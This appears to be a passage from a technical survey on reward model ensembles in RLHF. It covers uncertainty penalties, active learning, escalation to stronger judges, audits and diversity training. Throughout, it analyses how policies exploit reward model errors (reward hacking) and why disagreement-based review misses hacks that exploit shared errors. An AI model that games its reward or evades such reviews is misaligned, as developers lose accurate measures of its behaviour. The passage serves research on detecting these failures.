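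*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes a similar distance, measured from the responses the policy gave before reinforcement learning. Its derivation assumes a limit on the error in the last layer's weights, so the most that a response's reward can be overstated grows in proportion to the distance. Like the KL penalty, this discourages real improvements if they look very different from the policy's earlier responses.

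Neither method protects against a bias in how people labeled ordinary responses. The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the labels follow the true reward. If labelers favored confident answers throughout the training data, new confident answers would resemble that data, so the reward model's uncertainty about them would be low.

### Penalties that use the variance in other ways

Banerjee and colleagues tested their variance-weighted KL penalty on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The reward was the mean score of ten models built on Gemma-2B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained 80 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with an ordinary one. The weighted penalty cut the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%, but the average true reward hardly changed, at 0.34 against 0.31.

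Part of this effect may come from a stronger penalty overall. The ordinary version gives every response a weight of 1, while the weighted version uses the response's variance, and most of the variances Banerjee and colleagues report for their ensemble are well above 1. A run with a uniformly stronger penalty would show how much the differences in weight between responses matter.

Their other experiments rule out shared error by design. They asked a language model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for a range of plausible scores for each text, drew the training reward at random from that range, and defined the true reward as its midpoint. With Mistral-7B as the policy and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the risk that the policy ended up worse than it started fell from 36% to 7%. An error that shifted the judge's whole range would have shifted both the training reward and the "true" reward.

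The right size for a variance penalty is also unsettled. By default, Hahami and colleagues propose setting β in their formula to the KL penalty, which makes the weight 1/(2β). Coste and colleagues had success with a β of 0.01, which would give a weight of 50 under this formula, but they used weights of 0.1 and 0.5. With a weight of 50, Response A from the first hypothetical example would get a reward of about −52. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen weight may compensate for badly calibrated variances, and they allow a separate constant for the degree of caution. They did not test the default experimentally.

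### Replacing the ensemble with one model

Like WARM, *UMM-RM* is designed to keep the benefit of an ensemble in a single network. It copies some layers of a pretrained model into eight parallel "experts", trains them on human preferences so that they specialize, then merges them by weighted averaging into a model of the original size.

With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged reward model ran as fast as an ordinary one, while a four-member ensemble took 4.04 times as long. Training took about two hours, compared with four for the ensemble. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the policies that each method produced:

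| Opponent of the best merged model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The merged model's margin was smallest against the plain mean, which suggests the mean was the best of the three ensembles. This finding differs from the simulated-preference results but agrees with those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who also trained their ensemble members on human labels. This comparison of the ensembles is indirect, and the reward models were weak. A single TinyLlama reward model chose the preferred helpful answer only 44.6% of the time.

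The gold model in this experiment was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the same human preferences as the members, so it could miss any error that came from the labels. Even so, the merged model's gold score declined after its peak, though it stayed well above the ordinary reward model's. The experts start as identical copies and learn from the same data, so there is little reason to expect them to share fewer errors than separate fine-tuned members. As with WARM, merging also leaves no disagreement to monitor.

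Other recent methods estimate uncertainty from a single model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a weighted uncertainty estimate from each reward score before picking the best of n responses. It tests this on math and reasoning problems, including GSM8K and MATH-500. These problems have known answers, so an error that all reward models share can show up as a wrong answer.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a reward model to learn a distribution of scores for each response. On five sets of tasks with checkable answers, the model's average accuracy rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while some other reward models leveled off or became less accurate. A developer can draw more scores from the distribution to estimate its mean and spread more precisely. But the distribution reflects disagreement between human labelers as well as epistemic uncertainty. If the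 model has learned to overrate a kind of response, drawing more scores won't correct the error, because they all come from the same wrong distribution.

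## Tests of the warning signal: choosing queries and calling for human review

A measure of uncertainty is useful as a warning only if it is high where the scores are wrong. Researchers have tested ensemble disagreement in two ways. In active learning, they label the comparisons on which the ensemble members disagree most and check whether the reward model learns faster than it would from randomly chosen ones. In escalation, they send uncertain cases to a better judge and count the errors it corrects.

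### Small networks trained from scratch

According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), ensemble disagreement is the most common way to choose comparisons by uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips this way in their 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, and showed labelers about one in ten of the candidate pairs. Their ensembles normally had three members, all small networks trained from scratch.

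To measure the benefit of choosing pairs by disagreement, they repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs and changed nothing else. A program supplied the labels by comparing the clips' true rewards. The test covered eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 labels and five runs each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels and three runs each. By Gleave and Irving's count, choosing by disagreement made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the tasks.

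Christiano and colleagues chose queries by the variance of the ensemble's predictions, which made performance worse in some tasks. They call this a crude approximation and would rather choose each query by how much its answer is expected to help. High variance doesn't always mean a useful answer. If both clips show a robot falling over, the ensemble members may disagree about which fall is better, but the answer won't help a policy that has already learned to walk.

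### The negative result with language models

Gleave and Irving ran a similar test on language models and found no benefit. Every member started from the same model, which had 417 million parameters and was pretrained on web text. Each member got a new random final layer, and training then adjusted all its weights. The data were about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with the labels hidden at first. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one, until it had 4,096 labels. The researchers compared four ways of choosing:

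- **Random:** any of the 16.
- **Total uncertainty:** the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- **Variance:** the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.
- **Thompson sampling:** the comparison to which one randomly picked member gave the highest reward.

Over five training seeds, none of the other three methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice did. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and on summaries of news articles, which the reward models had not trained on.

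This failure may have occurred because disagreement was a poor guide to error, because the selection rules used a good guide badly, or because the comparisons were all about equally informative. Gleave and Irving tested the first explanation with an "oracle" labeler, a reward model trained on the full set of human labels. They treated the oracle's predicted probabilities as the truth and sampled new labels from them. They then trained an ensemble on a limited number of these labels. Because they knew the true probability for each comparison, they could measure the ensemble's error without label noise and check whether it was larger where the members disagreed more.

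Disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly correlated with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of errors. Larger language models did modestly better.

Even thousands of members may not be enough, although Gleave and Irving suggest they might be. If scores follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from three members has a typical relative error of about 100%, compared with about 22% for 42 members. The correlation was still weak at 42 members, even though most of this noise was gone.

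### Why good calibration didn't help

The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, labelers preferred it about 70% of the time. An ensemble can be well calibrated even if disagreement among its members is useless as a warning of errors.

Suppose every member of an ensemble gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 comparisons. The true probability is 70% for 800 of them, 95% for another 100, and 45% for the last 100. The average is exactly 70%, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, but it is 25 points off on 200 comparisons and its members don't disagree on any of them. Calibration is measured over the whole group, so it doesn't show whether a warning signal can pick out the bad predictions within it.

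Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found a similar mismatch in AI judges. On one set of chat comparisons, a small Mistral model was better calibrated than GPT-4. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for GPT-4. But Mistral's confidence was worse at separating its correct judgments from its wrong ones. It was higher for a randomly chosen correct judgment than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 63% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing.

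Choosing queries by total uncertainty has a different weakness, because it also favors comparisons on which people are evenly split. In the summary data, this label noise varied widely between comparisons and was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty.

Gleave and Irving suspect that disagreement was a weak signal because all the members came from one pretrained model. They say fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but that this also keeps the members alike. They propose fixing this by pretraining several smaller models or by building uncertainty into the pretrained model itself.

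They did not test this explanation, since none of their ensembles had separately pretrained members. Later seed experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues support it, since separately pretrained reward models exposed more of each other's overrating. But the task may also have left little room for better selection to help, because even with the full set of labels, a 417-million-parameter reward model agreed with the labelers only about 62% of the time.

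### Later gains from choosing comparisons

Disagreement among ensemble members can still be useful when they share a pretrained model. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, got a large benefit from ten small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model, Gemini Nano. They call the ensemble an epistemic neural network, meaning a network whose output also depends on a random index, which here picks one of the ten members. Training penalized each member for moving away from its own random starting weights, which preserved some of the initial differences. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses the same arrangement.

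Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the selection rule picked two of them for a simulated rater, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. To test what the ensemble had learned, the researchers had it choose the best of 100 new responses. The same rater then compared that choice with an ordinary response.

The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two ensemble members at random and sends the rater the response each one scores highest. It needed about 3,000 labels to match what randomly chosen pairs achieved with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best rule that used no uncertainty estimate, so the gain did not come only from asking about high-scoring responses.

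Another rule, infomax, picks the pair of responses on which the ensemble members' predicted preferences vary most, which is close to the variance rule that failed for Gleave and Irving. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax gathers information whether or not it helps to find good responses. For example, it may keep refining the score of a response already known to be poor.

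The two experiments differed in several other ways that could explain their opposite results, and neither group varied these factors one at a time. Dwaracherla and colleagues could choose from 4,950 pairs of new responses for each prompt, while Gleave and Irving chose one of 16 existing comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment also rewarded finding one very good response, which doesn't require accurate predictions for every pair. As in the gold-model experiments, the same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the results.

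Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. The ensemble's probabilities for single comparisons were about as good as a single reward model's. The ensemble was much better at predicting two labels jointly, which requires estimating how much learning one label should change the prediction for the other. A test of single predictions, such as a calibration plot, would not have shown this advantage.

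A Google DeepMind team with many of the same members later reported a similar gain for full training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma models with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the performance of standard training on 200,000. But they also updated both the reward model and the language model as labels came in, added a small positive bonus to every reward signal, and used a new selection rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ensemble.

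#### When a clear difference matters more than disagreement

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports less favorable results. The researchers collected responses from 30 open models, chose two per prompt and had a large language model label the pair. They then trained a language model and a reward model on each resulting dataset, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the gains over that starting model.

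| Rule for choosing pairs | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (infomax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30, chosen by the AI judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The researchers treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for the language model or 0.02 for the reward model. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs harmed the language model and did not clearly help the reward model. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice for both models. It often paired two strong answers, which gave the models little contrast to learn from.

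DeltaUCB selects pairs in which one response could be far better than the other. It raises one response's score and lowers the other's by a multiple of the spread in the ensemble members' scores, then picks the pair with the largest resulting gap. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones. But choosing the judge's best and worst responses did nearly as well without an ensemble, so most of the benefit probably comes from the quality gap. This result is therefore weak evidence that disagreement among ensemble members reveals errors.

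*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that uses no ensemble. The rule first picks the prompts on which the language model's own output is most uncertain, then picks response pairs with a large gap in implied reward. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some severe losses of general ability in the Gemma-2B runs. These runs also used newly generated responses, so fresh responses alone can't explain the success of Dwaracherla and colleagues.

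### Errors among the most disputed comparisons

The benefit of active learning depends on the selection rule and the training method as well as the warning signal, so sorting comparisons by disagreement and counting the errors is a more direct test of the signal. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) did this in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* with five preference models, which read two responses together and predict which is better. Each model learned from a separate set of prompts, and a language model supplied the labels.

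On 37,614 comparisons from new prompts, the averaged prediction was wrong 24.3% of the time. The error rate was 40.6% in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most and 8.0% in the tenth where they disagreed least. Disagreement was therefore a real but moderate signal of error. In 67% of cases, the models disagreed more on a randomly chosen error than on a randomly chosen correct prediction.

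These rates imply that a reviewer who checked the most disputed tenth of comparisons would see about 17% of all the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth. The reviewer would miss the rest, and the ensemble would already be right in about 59% of the disputed comparisons they checked.

Even this signal may partly reflect how close each comparison is. Formenti and colleagues measured the variance of predicted probabilities, which shrinks near 0% and 100%. The same small spread in the underlying scores produces about five times as much spread in probability around 50% as around 95%, and an ensemble also makes most of its mistakes on comparisons near 50%.

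Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to search for disputed comparisons. One writes a response that should cause little disagreement, and the other writes an alternative that should cause as much as possible. The researchers set a threshold that flagged 10% of the comparisons the models produced before this training, and these contained about 13% of the errors. After the training, the same threshold flagged 33.7% of comparisons, which contained 49.2% of the errors in a labeled sample.

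The higher figure comes from favorable conditions, because the second model was trained to cause disagreement. Ordinary reward training does not have that goal, and a disagreement penalty pushes the policy toward responses on which the models agree. The share of errors caught on one set of responses is therefore weak evidence of the share a developer would catch after optimizing against the ensemble.

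### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues sent an 8-billion-parameter preference model's most uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge, the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and measured how much accuracy improved. The uncertainty estimate comes from one model and grows with a comparison's distance from the training data, so the study tests escalation but not disagreement between ensemble members.

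They used RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2) and RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore misleading style. The table shows the net share of the preference model's errors that escalation removed, calculated from the accuracies on these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Errors removed, most uncertain cases | Errors removed, random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 15% | 2% |
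| RewardBench | 42.5% | 34% | 14% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 11% | 6% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 43% | 28% |

The judge makes mistakes too, and would have removed only 39% of the errors on RewardBench and 63% on RM-Bench if it had decided every case. On RewardBench, sending it 9.2% of cases achieved more than a third of the gain possible from sending it all of them.

The benefit was smaller on the RM-Bench pairs where style is most misleading. With 10.7% of all cases sent to the judge, choosing by uncertainty removed 8% of the errors on these pairs and random choice removed 6%. On the easiest pairs, the figures were 15% and 6%. The preference model was right on only 44.9% of the misleading pairs, so it had a systematic bias on them. Its uncertainty estimate was only slightly better than chance at finding the resulting errors. An ensemble trained on the same data could well share such a bias.

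The gains also shrank when Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of cases. It won 28.5% when the judge decided a similar number of cases chosen at random and 28.1% without the judge.

#### Setting the threshold with human labels

Jung and colleagues let a system of AI judges leave comparisons undecided, and a developer could send those to a person. A cheap judge evaluates each comparison first. To estimate its confidence, the system prompts it up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averages the results. If the confidence is too low, a stronger judge takes over. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the comparison stays undecided.

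The researchers choose each confidence threshold using about 500 comparisons that people have already labeled. They start with a very strict threshold and count how often the accepted judgments contradict the human labels. They use this count to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, then relax the threshold step by step as long as that limit stays below the target.

On comparisons of chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system decided 63.2% of cases and set aside the rest. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% it was designed for. On average, 85.8% of its decisions matched the human label, compared with 78.5% when GPT-4 decided every case.

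Some of the review effort would go to questions without a clear answer. When Jung and colleagues collected several human judgments per comparison, an average of 81.5% of people chose the majority answer in undecided cases, compared with 90.2% in decided ones. So the undecided cases were more often a matter of taste, which a reviewer can't settle.

The main strength of this method is its human labels, which can reveal mistakes that all the prompted versions of a judge share. When they do, the threshold becomes stricter. The same procedure would work with an ensemble's disagreement in place of the judge's confidence.

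The guarantee holds on average over cases like those in the labeled set, but a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of response. The system still met its targets when the answers came from chatbots absent from the labeled set. But nobody had optimized those chatbots against the judges, so this does not show that the guarantee would hold under such training.

### What review misses when errors are shared

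The share of reward hacks that a review catches can depend heavily on the type of error they exploit. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, 50 of which are reward hacks, and a person reviews the 100 responses on which the ensemble disagrees most and recognizes every hack among them. Suppose also that these 100 responses include 80% of the hacks that exploit member-specific errors. Disagreement gives no information about hacks that exploit shared errors, so the person reviews only 10% of those, the same share as for responses in general.

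| | 30 shared, 20 member-specific | 45 shared, 5 member-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hacks caught | 3 | 4.5 |
| Member-specific hacks caught | 16 | 4 |
| Total caught | 19 | 8.5 |
| Missed | 31 | 41.5 |

A random sample of 100 responses would include 5 hacks on average in either case. Reviewing by disagreement catches almost four times as many when 30 of the hacks are shared, but fewer than twice as many when 45 are. The 10% figure may also be too high. If the members agree unusually closely on a hack, as they did on response B in the first section, it is less likely to be reviewed than an average response.

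The developer might also wrongly conclude that the policy has improved. If the policy moves from the first case to the second during training, the reviewer finds 8 or 9 hacks instead of 19, although there are still 50. This shift is plausible because a disagreement penalty and retraining the reward models on cases the reviewer has corrected both mainly remove member-specific hacks.

A random audit of the unflagged responses would reveal the problem. In the second case, about 4.6% of those 900 responses are hacks. A random sample of 100 would contain four or five hacks on average and would have about a 1% chance of containing none. With a sample of 20, that chance is about 39%. If an audit of n responses finds no hacks, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% for a sample of 100 and 1% for 300.

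Because optimization favors high scores, a developer could audit high-scoring responses more often. The developer can still estimate the overall hack rate by recording each response's chance of selection and weighting each result by the inverse of that chance. The auditor, like the anchors in the theory section, must not share the ensemble's errors. An AI judge trained on the same labels is therefore unsuitable, and a rushed reviewer who likes long, confident answers may be too.

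## Trials of bootstrapping and diversity penalties

An audit measures how many errors the ensemble's disagreement fails to flag, but it doesn't make the members disagree more. Pretraining each member separately does, but it takes a lot of compute. Other remedies take less because they start every member from the same pretrained model and change how the members are fine-tuned.

### Giving each member its own sample

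Bootstrapping is the oldest of these remedies. In the standard version, each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the original dataset and equal to it in size. Some comparisons appear several times in a sample, and about 37% don't appear at all. The spread of the members then estimates how much the result would have changed if the developer had collected different comparisons.

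Training each ensemble member on a different random sample of the data can reveal a pattern that rests on only a few examples. Suppose eight comparisons pit an answer with a joke against one without, and the answer with the joke won five of them. If each member sees a random half of the data, as in Gleave and Irving's version, about one member in seven will see jokes lose more often than they win, so the members may disagree about jokes. This sampling does not reveal a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. If the longer summary won 60% of 90,000 comparisons, almost every random half would show a rate within half a percentage point of that, and every member could learn to prefer longer summaries.

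Gleave and Irving compared ensembles with and without bootstrapping at three model sizes, from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Disagreement tended to track error slightly better with bootstrapping, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and adding members helped more. The ensembles that failed to beat random choice in the paper's active learning test used bootstrapping, so a lack of it can't explain that failure.

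A common explanation for such weak results is that each ensemble member sees fewer distinct examples. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for this and still found no benefit over simpler ensembles. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, object that this study used small ensembles and data with little label noise, and evaluated predictions only one at a time. They argue that bootstrapping helps when some labels are much noisier than others.

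In a linear model, if the data determine a single best solution, ensemble members that differ only in their random start all reach it and never disagree. A developer can make them differ by pulling each one towards its own random set of weights during training, but the formulas for the linear case imply that the resulting variance grows with the square of the real variance. If the real variance for one weight is ten times that for another, the members' variance is 100 times as large, and no single rescaling corrects both. Bootstrapping, which here means adding fresh noise to each member's labels, can make the spread match the real uncertainty exactly, but this requires many members and knowledge of how noisy each label is.

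By this argument, bootstrapping should have worked well on the summary comparisons that Gleave and Irving used, because the label noise varied widely and the largest ensembles had 42 members, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They didn't pull the members towards random weights, though, and they measured errors on one comparison at a time, so a test of joint predictions might have shown more.

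### Splitting the data

A stricter version of bootstrapping trains each member on separate comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did with their two reward models in 2022. This split can detect errors that come from particular comparisons, such as a mislabeled pair. If a policy exploits one of these errors, only the score from the model trained on that comparison rises. The split can't detect habits that all the labelers share or errors from a common pretrained model.

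Splitting the training data between ensemble members makes some errors detectable without making them smaller. Suppose limited data causes an error variance of V/N in a model trained on N comparisons. If the data is split into J separate parts, each member trains on N/J comparisons and has an error variance of J × V/N. Averaging the J members brings this back to V/N, the same as for one model trained on everything. But the error from limited data now differs between members, so their disagreement can measure it, whereas members trained on the same N comparisons would share it. The calculation is optimistic because a member with a fifth of the data may also learn cruder rules, and averaging doesn't remove the resulting errors.

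### Pushing adapter weights apart

Developers can also penalize ensemble members directly for being alike. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary ensemble of low-rank adapters measured uncertainty poorly, then added such a penalty.

The method stacks the members' A matrices, the part of each adapter that multiplies the layer's input, and trains the members to increase the stack's rank, which is the number of independent directions it contains. Five identical adapters of rank 16 give a stack of rank 16, while five unrelated ones give a stack of rank 80.

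Maximizing the rank is computationally intractable, so Zhai and colleagues use the nuclear norm instead. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly each independent direction is present. They divide it by the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so that larger weights alone don't increase the result. If the 16 directions in each adapter are perpendicular and equally strong, this ratio is √16 = 4 for five identical adapters and √80, or about 8.9, for five unrelated ones.

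The trials covered two tasks, with an ensemble of five reward models for each. For Reddit summaries, the members were small OPT models from Meta, trained on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. For helpful answers, the members were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models trained on human labels.

| Reward model | Accuracy, OPT | Calibration error, OPT | Accuracy, Llama 2 | Calibration error, Llama 2 |
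|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, all weights trained | 69.4% | 0.485 | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Adapter ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Adapter ensemble with diversity penalty | 69.7% | 0.481 | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The penalty had no notable effect on OPT and slightly improved Llama 2. The calibration errors are strangely high throughout. By comparison, a model that ranked 70% of pairs correctly but gave every prediction 50% confidence would have an error of only about 0.2. The high values may come from how Zhai and colleagues rescaled the scores, setting the largest score difference in the test data to 99% confidence. The calibration errors are weak evidence for or against the penalty.

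The ensembles differed more clearly during reinforcement learning. Disagreement in the ordinary adapter ensemble rose steeply while the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was below 50 and its answers were still good. This made it hard to use disagreement to distinguish those answers from the overoptimized ones that came later. With the diversity penalty, disagreement rose gradually throughout. But each ensemble trained a separate policy, so the two curves also reflect differences in the policies' responses.

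More diverse adapters did not prevent overoptimization by themselves. When the policy optimized the diverse ensemble's mean score on summaries, the gold score still fell. It stopped falling once Zhai and colleagues subtracted a disagreement penalty from the reward, and it ended higher even though the ensemble's own score was lower. The disagreement penalty clearly helped in this experiment, but it is unclear how much the diversity penalty contributed, because the comparisons don't include a run that applies the same disagreement penalty to the ordinary adapter ensemble.

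#### Why different weights can give the same judgment

The stack of A matrices shows which directions the adapters read, but not how the adapters use them. Suppose one adapter reads the number of words in a response and another reads the number of sentences. The directions for these counts can be perpendicular in the network, so the stack looks diverse. But the two counts rise together in ordinary text, so both members may reward length and overrate the same padded answer.

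Members can also satisfy the penalty without changing their scores. If a rank-16 adapter uses only two directions for scoring, it can fill the other 14 with directions along which the inputs never vary, which raises the ratio.

The penalty may also have little to add, because the A matrices start out random, and random directions in a large space are already almost perpendicular. For five adapters of rank 16 with 4,096 inputs, the ratio at the start of training is about 8.92, against a maximum of 8.94. The penalty can therefore do little more than stop the adapters from growing alike during training, and differences in what the members score highly have to come from elsewhere.

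### Rewarding different outputs

Penalizing members for giving similar predictions avoids this problem but has a poor record with large networks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers and used four measures of diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and made no significant difference to another 29%. Discouraging diversity left 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

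They attribute the difference to how often the members are right. If four networks each give the correct answer a probability of 98%, they can only become more diverse if at least one of them gives it a lower probability. A penalty that made only wrong predictions differ would require information about which ones are wrong. In these experiments, most of the predictions that the penalty pushed into strong disagreement would have been correct without it. A developer who used that disagreement as a warning would send many good answers to review.

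Reward models may avoid part of this problem. They make many mistakes on new comparisons, so they have fewer confident, correct predictions that could be made worse. Their scores are also unbounded, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that large ensembles that predict numbers instead of classes can benefit from a diversity penalty. But their main experiments averaged probabilities, while reward model ensembles usually average scores, so neither result applies directly to them.

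Diversity may also matter less for detecting unfamiliar inputs than developers expect. An earlier paper from much of the same group, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), found that no measure of diversity contributed meaningfully to detection, and that a single larger network could match the ensemble. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that epistemic uncertainty collapses as networks become more complex. He suggests that a large network already works like an average of many smaller ones, and that averages differ less from one another than their parts do. If this holds for reward models, developers will have to do more to keep ensembles of larger models diverse.

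#### Disagreement that cancels out

Ensemble members can also learn to disagree even when they have learned the same things from the data. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) trained members together to minimize the error of their combined prediction, which is the one the developer uses. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, this also rewards diversity.

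Joint training gave worse results than independent training on all eight network types tested on ImageNet. An ensemble of five small ResNets reached 68.1% accuracy when its members were trained independently and 62.7% when they were trained jointly. Joint training increased diversity without changing the combined prediction, by shifting one member's predictions up and another's down by the same amount. On four regression tasks, constant offsets of this kind made up about half of the diversity under full joint training. Removing some members at test time then made predictions much worse, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled out. In image classification, the jointly trained ensembles also had a larger gap between training and test performance.

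Reward models would be especially prone to this. In the first hypothetical example, all five members overrate response B. If the first member adds three points to every score and the last subtracts three, the mean stays at 1.84 while the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 1.90. But the same shift applies to good responses, so the members now disagree about every response and their disagreement can't flag errors. Bradley-Terry training doesn't discourage such offsets, so any diversity penalty on reward models would have to act on score differences within a prompt instead of on the raw scores.

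Even that would not prevent every form of cancellation. If the members train on their mean score, one can reward length heavily while another penalizes it, with no effect on the mean. Zhai and colleagues trained their adapters this way, so this could have happened in their ensemble. They don't report the accuracy of individual members, which would help show whether it did. A developer can avoid the risk by training each member separately to fit the comparisons, as Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues did.

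### Disagreeing on unlabeled data

Two methods from 2022 train ensemble members to agree on the training data and differ on other data. This suits cases where several rules explain the labels equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn to recognize either the animal or the background. If all the members of an ordinary ensemble learn the easier rule, the ensemble won't reveal the ambiguity. The two rules give different answers for a cow in the desert, so a picture of one would reveal the ambiguity even without a label.

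The DivDis method puts several output layers on one shared network. Each must predict the training labels, while a penalty pushes their predictions on unlabeled data from the new setting to be statistically independent. The penalty targets independence rather than disagreement because an output layer that reversed all of another's answers on that data would disagree with it completely while relying on the same features. The developer then labels a few of the examples the output layers disagree on most and keeps the output layer that gets the most right.

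DivDis works best when the training data contain a perfect shortcut. In one test, every water bird in the training photographs appeared against water and every land bird against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. It does less well when the shortcut sometimes fails. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, it was 55.0% accurate on the hardest group, while the best rival method reached 81.1%.

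D-BAT, described by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. The first learns normally. The second has to fit the same labels but receives a penalty when it agrees with the first on the unlabeled data. For two classes the penalty is

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the same class. The term inside the logarithm is the chance that they would pick different classes. If both give 90%, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty 1.71. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty only 0.20.

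Pagliardini and colleagues also tested the warning signal by training ensembles on five classes of small photographs and showing them images from other classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 90%, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 70%. Accuracy on the familiar classes fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.2%.

The choice of unlabeled data matters a great deal. If it is easy to tell apart from the training data, the second network can learn the first one's rule and reverse it on unfamiliar inputs. It then disagrees as required but has learned nothing new. In a test on images with digits and vehicles side by side, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50% to 73% when the unlabeled images came from the test setting, but only to 58% when they showed other objects.

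Both papers tested classifiers rather than reward models, DivDis on images and text and D-BAT on images. The idea fits reward models well in one respect, because a policy can generate as many unlabeled responses as the developer wants. Suppose longer summaries in the training comparisons usually covered more of the post. One ensemble member could learn to reward length and another coverage, and both would fit the labels. A penalty on agreement would push their scores apart on summaries that a policy padded with repetition, and a few new human labels would show which member to trust.

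DivDis assumes that several rules fit the training labels almost perfectly, but human comparisons are so noisy that no rule does. The pressure to disagree could then just make some members less accurate. The policy also keeps changing, so members that disagree on its current responses may all reward a hack it finds later. The developer would have to retrain them on new responses, as in the next method.

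### Searching for responses that split the members

Adversarial training looks for the errors of one reward model and adds them to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a second reward model as a check. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that maximize

score from the target model − λ × score from the second model,

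provided that the target scores the response above what the starting policy usually gets.

The weight λ has to be large, and the values tried ranged from 8 to 12. Suppose the target gives one response 6 points and the second model gives it 2.5, while another response gets 1 point from the target and −2 from the second model. With λ = 1, the search ranks the first response higher (3.5 against 3), although both models score it well and differ only on how well. With λ = 10, it ranks the second response higher (21 against −19), and that response is far more likely to be bad. In a simulated experiment, equal weights cut the share of successful attacks from 93% to 16%.

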